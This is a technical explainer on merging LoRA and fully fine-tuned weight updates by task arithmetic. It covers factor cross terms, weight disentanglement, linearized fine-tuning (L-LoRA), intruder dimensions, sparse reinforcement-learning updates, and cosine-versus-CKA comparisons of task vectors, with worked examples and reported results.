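Multiplying both low-rank factors of an adapter by a coefficient $\lambda$ scales the weight change by $\lambda^2$, so a coefficient of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the update and a coefficient of 2 makes it four times as large. Multiplying only one factor by $\lambda$, or both by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ if $\lambda$ is positive, scales the weight change by $\lambda$. Two studies that report the same best coefficient may have applied updates of different strengths if one scaled both factors by it and the other scaled only one.

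### Adding products and adding factors

Task arithmetic with two LoRA updates calls for the sum of the products, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. Adding the factors first and then multiplying gives two more terms:

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

Neither training run produced the cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$. Their effect can be large even when the two updates have nothing to do with each other. Take two rank-1 adapters for a 2 × 2 matrix:

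$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Summing the products gives the identity matrix, and summing the factors gives a matrix of ones:

$$B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

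The first adapter responds only to the first entry of the input and changes only the first entry of the output. The second adapter does the same with the second entries. For the input (3, 0), the sum of products adds (3, 0) to the layer's output, as the first adapter would alone. The sum of factors adds (3, 3). The extra 3 comes from $B_2A_1$, which uses the first adapter's input entry to change the second adapter's output entry.

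Adding the factors of $n$ adapters gives $n$ intended terms and $n(n-1)$ unintended cross terms, so seven adapters give seven intended terms and 42 cross terms.

Zhang and colleagues define addition factor by factor, with weights $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the merged weight change is

$$\tfrac14\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right),$$

so each task's own update enters at a quarter of its strength. Averaging the products would keep half.

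A further difficulty is that a weight change doesn't determine its factors. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A).$$

$M$ can reorder the $r$ components, mix them or reverse their signs. Suppose one training run ends at $(B, A)$ and another at $(-B, -A)$. Both have learned the same weight change, $BA$, so adding the products gives $2BA$, but adding the factors separately and then multiplying gives zero. In general, the third column of $B$ in one run need not have the same function as the third column in another.

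A common starting point reduces the problem. Suppose that both runs start from the same random matrix $A_0$, with $B = 0$ as usual, and write $D_1 = A_1 - A_0$ and $D_2 = A_2 - A_0$ for the changes that training makes to $A$. Adding the changes in the factors to their starting values gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_0 + D_1 + D_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1D_2 + B_2D_1.$$

The cross terms now contain only the changes in $A$, so they are small if $A$ changes little and zero if it stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues gave their adapters the same starting values in most experiments. When they merged pairs of adapters with different random starting values, the results were only slightly worse.

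(IA)³ avoids cross terms because it trains a single vector where LoRA trains two factors. Adding two (IA)³ updates gives the combined vector $l_1 + l_2 - 1$. For example, if an entry is 1.1 in one adapter and 0.8 in the other, the combined entry is 0.9.

### The rank of a sum

The rank of a sum of LoRA updates is at most the sum of their ranks:

$$\text{rank}\left(\Delta W_1 + \dots + \Delta W_n\right) \le r_1 + \dots + r_n.$$

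Adding eight rank-16 updates to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can produce a weight change of rank 128. The rank of the sum usually equals the total of the updates' ranks, unless that total exceeds the size of the matrix or the updates share directions. For example, subtracting an update from itself leaves rank 0.

A developer can store the exact sum as a larger LoRA adapter by placing the factors next to each other:

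$$B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $B_1$ and $B_2$ by separate coefficients scales each update. The file grows with every adapter, and the eight rank-16 updates need 1,048,576 numbers for this one matrix. Adding the factors instead keeps the file at its original size but limits the result to rank 16. In the 2 × 2 example, the correct sum is the identity matrix, which has rank 2, so no rank-1 adapter could store it. A developer can avoid this storage problem by folding the sum into the base weights.

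### Weight disentanglement

Adding the adapters' products, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, gives the intended weights, but the second adapter may still change what the model does on the first task. In a single layer, the second adapter maps an input $x$ to $B_2A_2x$. If $A_2x = 0$ for every input that arises in task 1, this adapter has no effect on task 1 in that layer. That remains true when the products are added, but adding the factors to get $(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2)$ can let the second adapter affect task 1, because the cross term $B_2A_1$ still acts on those inputs.

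Real inputs rarely satisfy such a condition exactly, and a network has many layers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore define weight disentanglement by the output of the whole network. Let $D_t$ (now a set, not a matrix) contain the inputs of task $t$. The network $f$ is weight-disentangled for a set of task vectors if

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \sum_t g_t(x;\, \alpha_t\tau_t) + g_0(x),$$

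where each $g_t$ is zero for inputs outside $D_t$, and $g_0$ is the base model's output for inputs from none of the tasks and zero for all others. For a picture of a traffic sign, only the term for traffic signs remains.

The definition assumes that the tasks' inputs don't overlap, which suits image benchmarks better than steering behaviour. Politeness and caution can both affect the answer to the same question, and the definition doesn't specify what the combined model should do in that case.

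To measure how far a model departs from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare its predictions with one task vector and with two:

$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_t}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f_t(x),\; f_{12}(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_t$ is the network with weights $\theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t$, $f_{12}$ is the network with both task vectors added at strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}$ means the average over inputs from task $t$. For classification, the distance is 1 if the predicted classes differ and 0 if they agree. If adding the digits vector changes the prediction for 5% of traffic signs, and adding the traffic-sign vector changes it for 10% of digits, the disentanglement error $\xi$ is 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 2.

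The error counts all changed predictions, even those that become correct, because it doesn't depend on the correct labels. A low error therefore shows that updates are independent, but not that they work. For example, two task vectors of length zero have no error because they never interfere with each other, but they leave the model unchanged.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed the error for CLIP models with coefficients from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test images per dataset. The error was lowest in a region around the base model, which was wider for larger models. This is consistent with addition working better in larger models.

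### The tangent approximation

Researchers had earlier proposed a simple explanation for task arithmetic, which was that fine-tuning changes a large pretrained network so little that the network behaves almost linearly. A first-order Taylor expansion expresses this idea:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes. For the one-weight function $w^2$, the linear approximation near $w = 3$ is the tangent line $9 + 6(w - 3)$. At $w = 3.1$ it gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but farther away, at $w = 5$, it gives 21 when the true value is 25.

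In such a model, the effects of task vectors simply add up:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2) = f(x;\theta_0) + \alpha_1\tau_1^\top\nabla_\theta f + \alpha_2\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f,$$

with every gradient taken at $\theta_0$. No term depends on both vectors at once, so applying one does not alter the effect of the other.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether linearity explains task arithmetic in CLIP. They fine-tuned the models normally and then applied the task vectors to the linear approximation. This would have made little difference if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, but accuracy on single tasks fell clearly, and average accuracy after adding eight vectors fell by 14 points in the smallest model and about 10 in the other two. The success of task arithmetic in the ordinary models therefore depended partly on their nonlinear behaviour,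 so linearity is not necessary. The functions $g_t$ in the definition of disentanglement may depend on the weights in any way, as long as each affects only its own task.

Linearity is not sufficient either, because a task vector can still change the output on other tasks' inputs. On a picture of a traffic sign, the digits vector contributes $\alpha_2\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, and the linear formula does not make this term zero. In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearized networks from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The smallest network averaged 27.8% on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave 3.8%, no better than the 5.3% of the untrained network. Ordinary networks with random starting weights also failed, falling from 48.5% on single tasks to 5.5% after addition.

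What pretraining seems to supply is a separation between kinds of input. The neural tangent kernel describes this for linearized networks:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

A training step on example $x'$ moves the weights along the gradient for $x'$, so it changes the output for $x$ in proportion to the kernel $k(x, x')$. If the kernel is near zero whenever $x$ is a traffic sign and $x'$ is a digit, training on digits barely changes the outputs for traffic signs.

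Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues make this precise using the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic patterns that a linearized network combines to form everything it can learn. They prove that task arithmetic works if each task uses only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs. This condition is not always necessary, because patterns that are nonzero outside a task's inputs can sometimes cancel each other there. In other cases, they cannot cancel. For example, when data is spread evenly around a ring, the patterns of an untrained, fully connected network are sine waves that cover the whole ring, and task arithmetic is provably impossible.

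In pretrained CLIP, the patterns used to classify satellite photographs were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars. This localization was poor in a randomly initialized CLIP. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) also presents task localization as an empirical result. How pretraining produces it remains an open question, so the theory can't yet predict from a model's training which tasks will combine well.

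Linearity isn't sufficient, but it helps when the model is pretrained. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned the linear approximation directly, which recovered most of the single-task accuracy lost when the approximation is applied after ordinary training. The table compares this linearized fine-tuning with ordinary full fine-tuning, in percent.

| CLIP model | Addition, ordinary | Addition, linearized | Target task after subtraction, ordinary | Target task after subtraction, linearized |
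|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Linearization improved addition by 3.4 to 5.8 points and made subtraction more thorough, with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. But when a vision model had been pretrained only to classify ImageNet, linearized fine-tuning taught it each task less well, so combining the tasks gave lower absolute accuracy despite a smaller relative loss. Running the linearized model also takes two to three times as much computation, and the improved task vectors belong to that model, not to the original network.

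### L-LoRA: linearizing only the adapter

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, tried to get the benefit more efficiently by linearizing only the adapters. They call the LoRA version of this method L-LoRA.

They begin by extending disentanglement to PEFT. The base weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed, and the task vector contains the changes in the trainable parameters $\phi$:

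$$\nu_i = \phi_i - \phi_0.$$

The definition of disentanglement and the formula for $\xi$ stay the same, except that $\phi_0 + \lambda_i\nu_i$ replaces $\theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t$. This has the advantage of also covering bottleneck adapters, which have no equivalent weight change. For LoRA, however, $\phi$ consists of the factors, so adding these task vectors adds the factors and introduces the cross terms $B_1D_2$ and $B_2D_1$. The measured error then includes interference that adding the products would avoid.

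L-LoRA applies the Taylor expansion to the adapter parameters alone. With the base weights held fixed, a task vector $\nu$ gives

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\,\phi_0 + \nu) = f(x;\phi_0) + \nu^\top\nabla_\phi f(x;\phi_0).$$

LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at a random matrix $A_0$. If $D$ is the change in $A$ during training, the weight change is $B(A_0 + D) = BA_0 + BD$. Since $B$ starts at zero, $BD$ is a product of two changes, so L-LoRA's first-order expansion drops it and keeps only $BA_0$. L-LoRA therefore learns only through $B$, and $A_0$ stays fixed. Tang and colleagues gave all adapters the same random starting values, so every task shares $A_0$ and the cross terms vanish.

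L-LoRA differs from ordinary LoRA both in being linear and in having no cross terms, so comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters more. Testing ordinary LoRA with summed products would help separate the effects of the two differences.

It is also not entirely clear how much of the network L-LoRA makes linear. The formula expands the output of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues describe the method as linearizing only the adapter modules. If only the modules are linear, the rest of the network can still make two updates interact. L-LoRA's low resource use suggests that only the modules are linear, since expanding the whole output would require derivatives through most of the network. The table gives Tang and colleagues' measurements for CLIP ViT-B/16 with batches of 64 images and rank-16 LoRA.

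| Method | Training steps per second | Training memory | Batches per second in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.97 | 12.4 GB | 8.92 | 1.6 GB |
| Full linearization | 1.49 | 20.1 GB | 2.50 | 3.7 GB |
| LoRA | 3.83 | 9.1 GB | 8.60 | 1.6 GB |
| L-LoRA | 3.24 | 9.2 GB | 7.23 | 1.8 GB |

L-LoRA was about 15% slower than LoRA in training and 16% slower at inference, and it used almost the same amount of memory. Compared with full fine-tuning, full linearization halved the training speed and cut the inference speed by more than two-thirds.

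### Merging results for L-LoRA

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on seven image tasks and Flan-T5-base, a small language model, on seven tasks from GLUE. They merged every group of two or more tasks, 120 in all, and tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They tested three merging methods besides task arithmetic. Simple averaging gives every adapter the same weight. TIES-Merging removes small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones. LoraHub searches for a separate weight for each adapter using a few examples.

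The next table gives the normalized scores, as fractions of 1, when all seven image tasks are merged.

| Merging method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | L-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| LoraHub | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

L-LoRA did better than LoRA with all four methods. With task arithmetic, it did better on each of the seven tasks, and the largest gain was on photographs of house numbers, from 0.48 to 0.78. L-LoRA also had a higher average than full fine-tuning with task arithmetic, but full fine-tuning did better on the satellite photographs in EuroSAT (0.87 against 0.65) and on house numbers (0.85 against 0.78). With TIES-Merging, full fine-tuning had the higher average.

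On the language tasks, adapters did worse than full fine-tuning. Averaged over all 120 groups, task arithmetic gave normalized scores of 0.32 with full fine-tuning, 0.21 with LoRA and 0.26 with L-LoRA. These averages cover all seven tasks for each merged model, including tasks whose vectors were not merged, so they do not measure only how well the vectors combine.

Normalized scores also make L-LoRA look better, because its single-task accuracy was the lowest of the three methods. An adapter that learned nothing would get a normalized score of 1. Tang and colleagues also used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for all three methods on the image tasks. Later comparisons found that LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, so both kinds of adapter had probably learned less than they could.

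A smaller experiment shows how much this matters. Tang and colleagues' original prompts for the language tasks didn't tell the model which answers were allowed, so they wrote clearer prompts for three tasks, retrained the models and merged them by simple averaging. The results below give accuracy as a fraction of 1.

| Method | Average before merging | Average after merging | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
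| Full fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| LoRA | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| L-LoRA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

L-LoRA ranked first by normalized score, but in actual accuracy it beat LoRA and did not beat full fine-tuning. Nearly all of its advantage over LoRA came from MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 0.73 to LoRA's 0.63. With the original prompts, the merged LoRA and L-LoRA models had both scored 0.00 on MNLI, and L-LoRA was slightly worse than LoRA overall (0.20 to 0.25). Part of the poor language result therefore came from the prompts rather than from interference between weights.

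Two further findings support the idea that L-LoRA's updates are more independent. Its task vectors were closer to perpendicular than LoRA's, and in Flan-T5 its disentanglement error stayed low over a wider region around the base model. LoRA sometimes did better when merging a few tasks, but L-LoRA overtook it as the number of tasks grew. Linearity would explain this pattern, but so would the absence of cross terms, whose number grows almost with the square of the number of adapters. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* pursues a similar goal by choosing which of the base model's own weights to train.

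### Small and large coefficients

The Taylor expansion also suggests how steering should depend on the scaling coefficients. Its next term introduces an interaction between the two task vectors:

$$\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\tau_1^\top H\,\tau_2,$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Halving both coefficients halves each vector's linear effect but reduces this interaction to a quarter. Doubling them makes the interaction four times as large. At small coefficients, the effects of different vectors should therefore come close to adding up, and at large ones they should increasingly disturb each other. The CLIP measurements agree, since the error rose when both coefficients exceeded 1.

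Small coefficients don't remove every side effect. If a task vector has a linear effect on inputs outside its task, that effect shrinks at the same rate as the intended one, so weaker steering doesn't improve the ratio between them. In classification, a slight side effect often leaves the predicted class unchanged, so small coefficients seem to have fewer side effects than they do. Text generation may reveal smaller shifts, because each one can change the probability of a word.

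Subtracting an adapter should mirror adding it only when the coefficient is small. For example, if the output is $w^2$ and $w = 3$, raising or lowering $w$ by 0.1 changes the output by +0.61 or −0.59, but raising or lowering it by 2 changes the output by +16 or −8. A coefficient that works for strengthening a behaviour may therefore be wrong for weakening it.

LoRA adds a complication if the coefficient multiplies the changes in both factors, as in the definition used by Tang and colleagues. The resulting weight change is

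$$(\lambda B)(A_0 + \lambda D) = \lambda BA_0 + \lambda^2 BD.$$

At $\lambda = 0.3$, the operation scales the part of the update that depends on the learned change in $A$ by only 0.09, and the rest by 0.3. At $\lambda = -1$, it adds the first part and subtracts the rest. Scaling the product $BA$ avoids both problems.

The coefficient at which steering stops working depends on the length of the task vector and the curvature of the model's output in that direction. Both vary with the model, the task and the training method, so the theory does not give its value.

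## Measurements of trained weight changes

The theory does not predict what weight changes training produces, so researchers have measured them for full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning and LoRA produce quite different changes even when the two models are equally accurate, but it is less clear which differences matter for task arithmetic.

### The rank of full updates

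LoRA is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank weight change. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) checked whether full fine-tuning produces such a change. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. For each weight change, they counted how many of the largest singular values account for 90% of the sum of all the squared singular values. After only 0.25 billion tokens, this number was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices.

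An update can have high rank even if the task doesn't need thousands of directions. Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives similar singular values, so much of a full update may consist of small, diffuse changes with little effect. Low-rank solutions can also exist when full fine-tuning doesn't find them. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning of the same model on programming questions and answers, but not on raw Python code. Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the updates only for the raw code, so updates from question-and-answer training may have lower rank.

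Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also found high-rank updates in a much smaller model, RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MNLI. They measured effective rank, which accounts for the relative sizes of the singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 has rank 2 but an effective rank of about 1.15. The updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400.

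### New singular directions in LoRA models

Each singular value $\sigma_i$ of a matrix belongs to a pair of singular vectors of length 1, an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. The matrix is the sum of these parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the output directions of each matrix before and after fine-tuning. They call a direction $u$ in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every output direction of the base matrix is below a threshold $\epsilon$. This is possible even though the base matrix's directions span the whole space. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, a vector with equal components along all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

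They looked for intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of each matrix in RoBERTa-base, trained on six classification tasks, and in Llama models trained on code, mathematics or instructions. LoRA models had intruder dimensions at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with $\epsilon$ between 0.6 and 0.9. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 also had none, so the low rank seems to be part of the cause. For code, however, LoRA and full fine-tuning looked much alike when the count went beyond the ten strongest directions.

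Intruder dimensions seem to cause forgetting. In each matrix with intruder dimensions, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied only the strongest one by a factor $\lambda$. They measured how this changed accuracy on the trained task and how it changed forgetting, which is the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data. The table gives the percentage changes for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | LoRA rank | Accuracy at λ = 0.7 | Forgetting at λ = 0.7 | Accuracy at λ = 0.3 | Forgetting at λ = 0.3 |
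|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Code | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| Code | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

A mild reduction lowered accuracy only slightly and reduced forgetting substantially. A strong reduction sometimes lowered accuracy much more, especially for mathematics at rank 16. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring direction that came from pretraining made forgetting worse, so the benefit depends on which strong direction is shrunk.

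Subtracting the adapter should add an intruder dimension of similar strength and opposite sign, because the base model has none to cancel. This might also cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues only tested values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, so their experiments do not show whether it does.

A test on RoBERTa comes closer to adding several adapters. The model was trained on six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next was trained. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, with the lowest ranks doing worst. Task arithmetic differs from this test in that every adapter starts from the same base model.

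Training settings also affect these measurements. Training RoBERTa with LoRA at higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions but similar task accuracy. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although it usually forgets less. At rank 768, the update had an effective rank above 100 when the constant $\alpha$ was twice the rank, but below 50 when $\alpha$ was fixed at 8. Freezing $A$ and training only $B$ sharply reduced the number of intruder dimensions. L-LoRA also keeps $A$ fixed, so it may have fewer of them too.

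### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce sparse updates even when every weight is trainable. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices. In the four models for which the paper reports update rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

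LoRA updates, by contrast, are dense but low in rank. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning experiments, so very different weight changes can give the same accuracy.

The sparsity seems to depend more on the training data than on reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised training on the model's own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on answers unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found variation among supervised models, with 2.3% to 60.4% of weights unchanged, compared with 46.5% to 85.7% in models trained by reinforcement learning.

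Separate runs tend to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model was almost identical to the first and scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the first model.

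Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients, but about 99% showed no change in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format the models run in. This format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.05, the smallest change that bfloat16 can record is about 0.0002. A typical step at the learning rate they used is about 0.000003, so the recorded weight would change only after about 65 steps in the same direction. They also cite a finding that training entirely in 32-bit numbers removes the sparsity.

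*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing bias more visible. According to the paper, reinforcement learning avoids the weights that contribute most to a matrix's largest singular directions. The updated weights overlapped with these high-contribution weights less than chance would predict, and the overlap was even lower when small weights were removed from the high-contribution group. This pattern fits the argument, but rounding could also explain it, since a larger weight needs a larger change before the change is visible.

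Rounding can also erase small changes during weight-space steering. If training moved a weight by one bfloat16 step, scaling that change by 0.3 makes it less than half a step, so adding it to the base weight in bfloat16 has no effect. Many entries in a reinforcement-learning task vector could disappear this way, so it is safer to do the arithmetic and store the result in 32-bit numbers.

### Cosine similarity and output alignment

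Two comparisons of CLIP models trained on different image tasks seem to disagree about whether full or LoRA updates are more alike across tasks. Tang and colleagues found that task vectors from full fine-tuning were closer to perpendicular than those from LoRA, both in CLIP and in the language model Flan-T5. *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* (2024), which introduced the KnOTS merging method, reports that the outputs of full updates were well aligned across tasks, while those of LoRA updates were much less so. Each finding has been used to explain why full task vectors merge better.

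| | Tang and colleagues | *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cosine similarity of task vectors | Centered kernel alignment of the updates' outputs |
| What represents a LoRA update | Changes in the factors $B$ and $A$ | The product $BA$ |
| Needs input data | No | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Closer to perpendicular | High alignment |
| LoRA | Further from perpendicular | Much lower alignment |

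For LoRA, the cosine depends on whether it compares factors or products. Over the factors, as Tang and colleagues compute it, the cosine for two adapters is

$$\frac{\langle B_1, B_2\rangle + \langle D_1, D_2\rangle}{\sqrt{\|B_1\|^2 + \|D_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|B_2\|^2 + \|D_2\|^2}}, \qquad D_i = A_i - A_0,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a matrix's entries written as one vector. The cosine between the actual weight changes is

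$$\frac{\langle B_1A_1,\; B_2A_2\rangle}{\|B_1A_1\|\,\|B_2A_2\|}.$$

The cosine between two adapters' factor changes can differ a lot from the cosine between their products. Suppose that both adapters start from $A_0 = (1, 1)$, end with $B_1 = B_2 = (1, 0)^\top$, and have $A_1 = (1, 0)$ and $A_2 = (0, 1)$. The changes in $A$ are $(0, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The cosine is 0.5 over the factors but 0 over the products, because the two weight changes have their only nonzero entries in different positions. The two cosines are nearly equal if $A$ hardly moves from a shared random start. The results from Tang and colleagues are therefore a good guide to the cosine between weight changes only if training changed $A$ little.

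Tang and colleagues argue that comparing vectors with such different numbers of parameters is fair because the missing positions can be filled with zeros. The zeros leave the cosine unchanged, but full updates may still look more independent simply because they contain unrelated noise. Suppose the useful parts of two updates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and each update also contains unrelated noise of length 2. The cosine of the complete updates is then about 0.5/5, or 0.1. The noise-like singular values that Biderman and colleagues found make this explanation plausible, although they come from a different model.

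Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares outputs. Pass $n$ inputs through the first update, put the outputs $\Delta W_1 x$ in the rows of a matrix $X$, and subtract the mean of each column. Do the same with the second update to get $Y$. The table $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of the outputs for every pair of inputs, and the simplest version of CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

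$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\; YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

It is high when both updates treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, even if the outputs themselves point in different directions.

Two full updates can therefore be perpendicular and still perfectly aligned. For example, let

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

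Suppose one matrix leaves every input unchanged and another rotates it by 90 degrees. Their cosine similarity is 0. But rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the dot products between them, so the CKA between the two sets of outputs is 1.

Low-rank updates can instead have a higher cosine and a lower CKA. For example, two rank-1 updates could share $B = (1, 0)^\top$ and have $A_1 = (1, 0)$ and $A_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. The cosine between their products is 0.5, but the CKA is 0.25 if the two input entries are independent and have equal variance. In these examples, the full updates are closer to perpendicular by cosine but better aligned by CKA than the LoRA updates, so both findings can be true.

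Rank alone can also produce a gap in CKA. For two unrelated random updates to a 768 × 768 matrix, and enough inputs that vary equally in all directions, CKA is about 0.5 if the updates have full rank, because full-rank random matrices roughly preserve which inputs are similar. At rank 16, it is about 16/768, or 0.02, because each update responds to only a few directions and the two sets hardly overlap. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these numbers don't predict the values for CLIP, but they show that low CKA between LoRA updates need not mean that the adapters learned conflicting things.

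### Orthogonal vectors that merge badly

*Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* uses a tiny network to show that orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. The network has two weights and computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Both weights start at 0. After training, the first model has $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = 1$, so it gives a positive output only for positive inputs. The second has $W_1 = -1$ and $W_2 = 1$ and gives a positive output only for negative inputs. The task vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are perpendicular. Adding them with coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ gives

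$$f(x) = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\text{ReLU}\big((\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x\big).$$

The merged model behaves like whichever model has the larger coefficient ($\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_2$) and gets the other model's answers wrong. If the coefficients are equal, the output is always 0.

The merge fails even when one function could do both tasks, so the failure isn't due only to the two models giving opposite answers to the same inputs. Suppose the first task contains only positive numbers, the second only negative ones, and the correct output is always $|x|$. Each model does its own task perfectly, but for any positive coefficients, the merged model outputs 0 for at least one task. A network with a separate hidden unit for each task could avoid this.

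CKA would not predict the failure either. In the first layer, one update maps $x$ to $x$ and the other maps it to $-x$. Reversing the sign of all outputs leaves the dot products between them unchanged, so the CKA is exactly 1.

Larger models can show a similar failure. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of mathematics models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model and found that the cosine similarity between their weight changes was near 0 in nearly every layer. This is compatible with the shared positions that Mukherjee and colleagues found, since two changes can affect the same positions and still be perpendicular, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are. When Wu and colleagues merged two such 7-billion-parameter models, every standard method they tried gave lower accuracy on school mathematics problems than the average of the two originals. Merging two supervised models raised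 accuracy, but those models started lower and had more room to improve.

All these comparisons are correlational, and the models differ in more than the form of their updates. The fully fine-tuned models in the CKA comparison came from earlier work by Ilharco and colleagues, while the LoRA models had adapters only in their attention layers. The learning rate that Tang and colleagues used for the image tasks probably left LoRA undertrained, whereas Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method.

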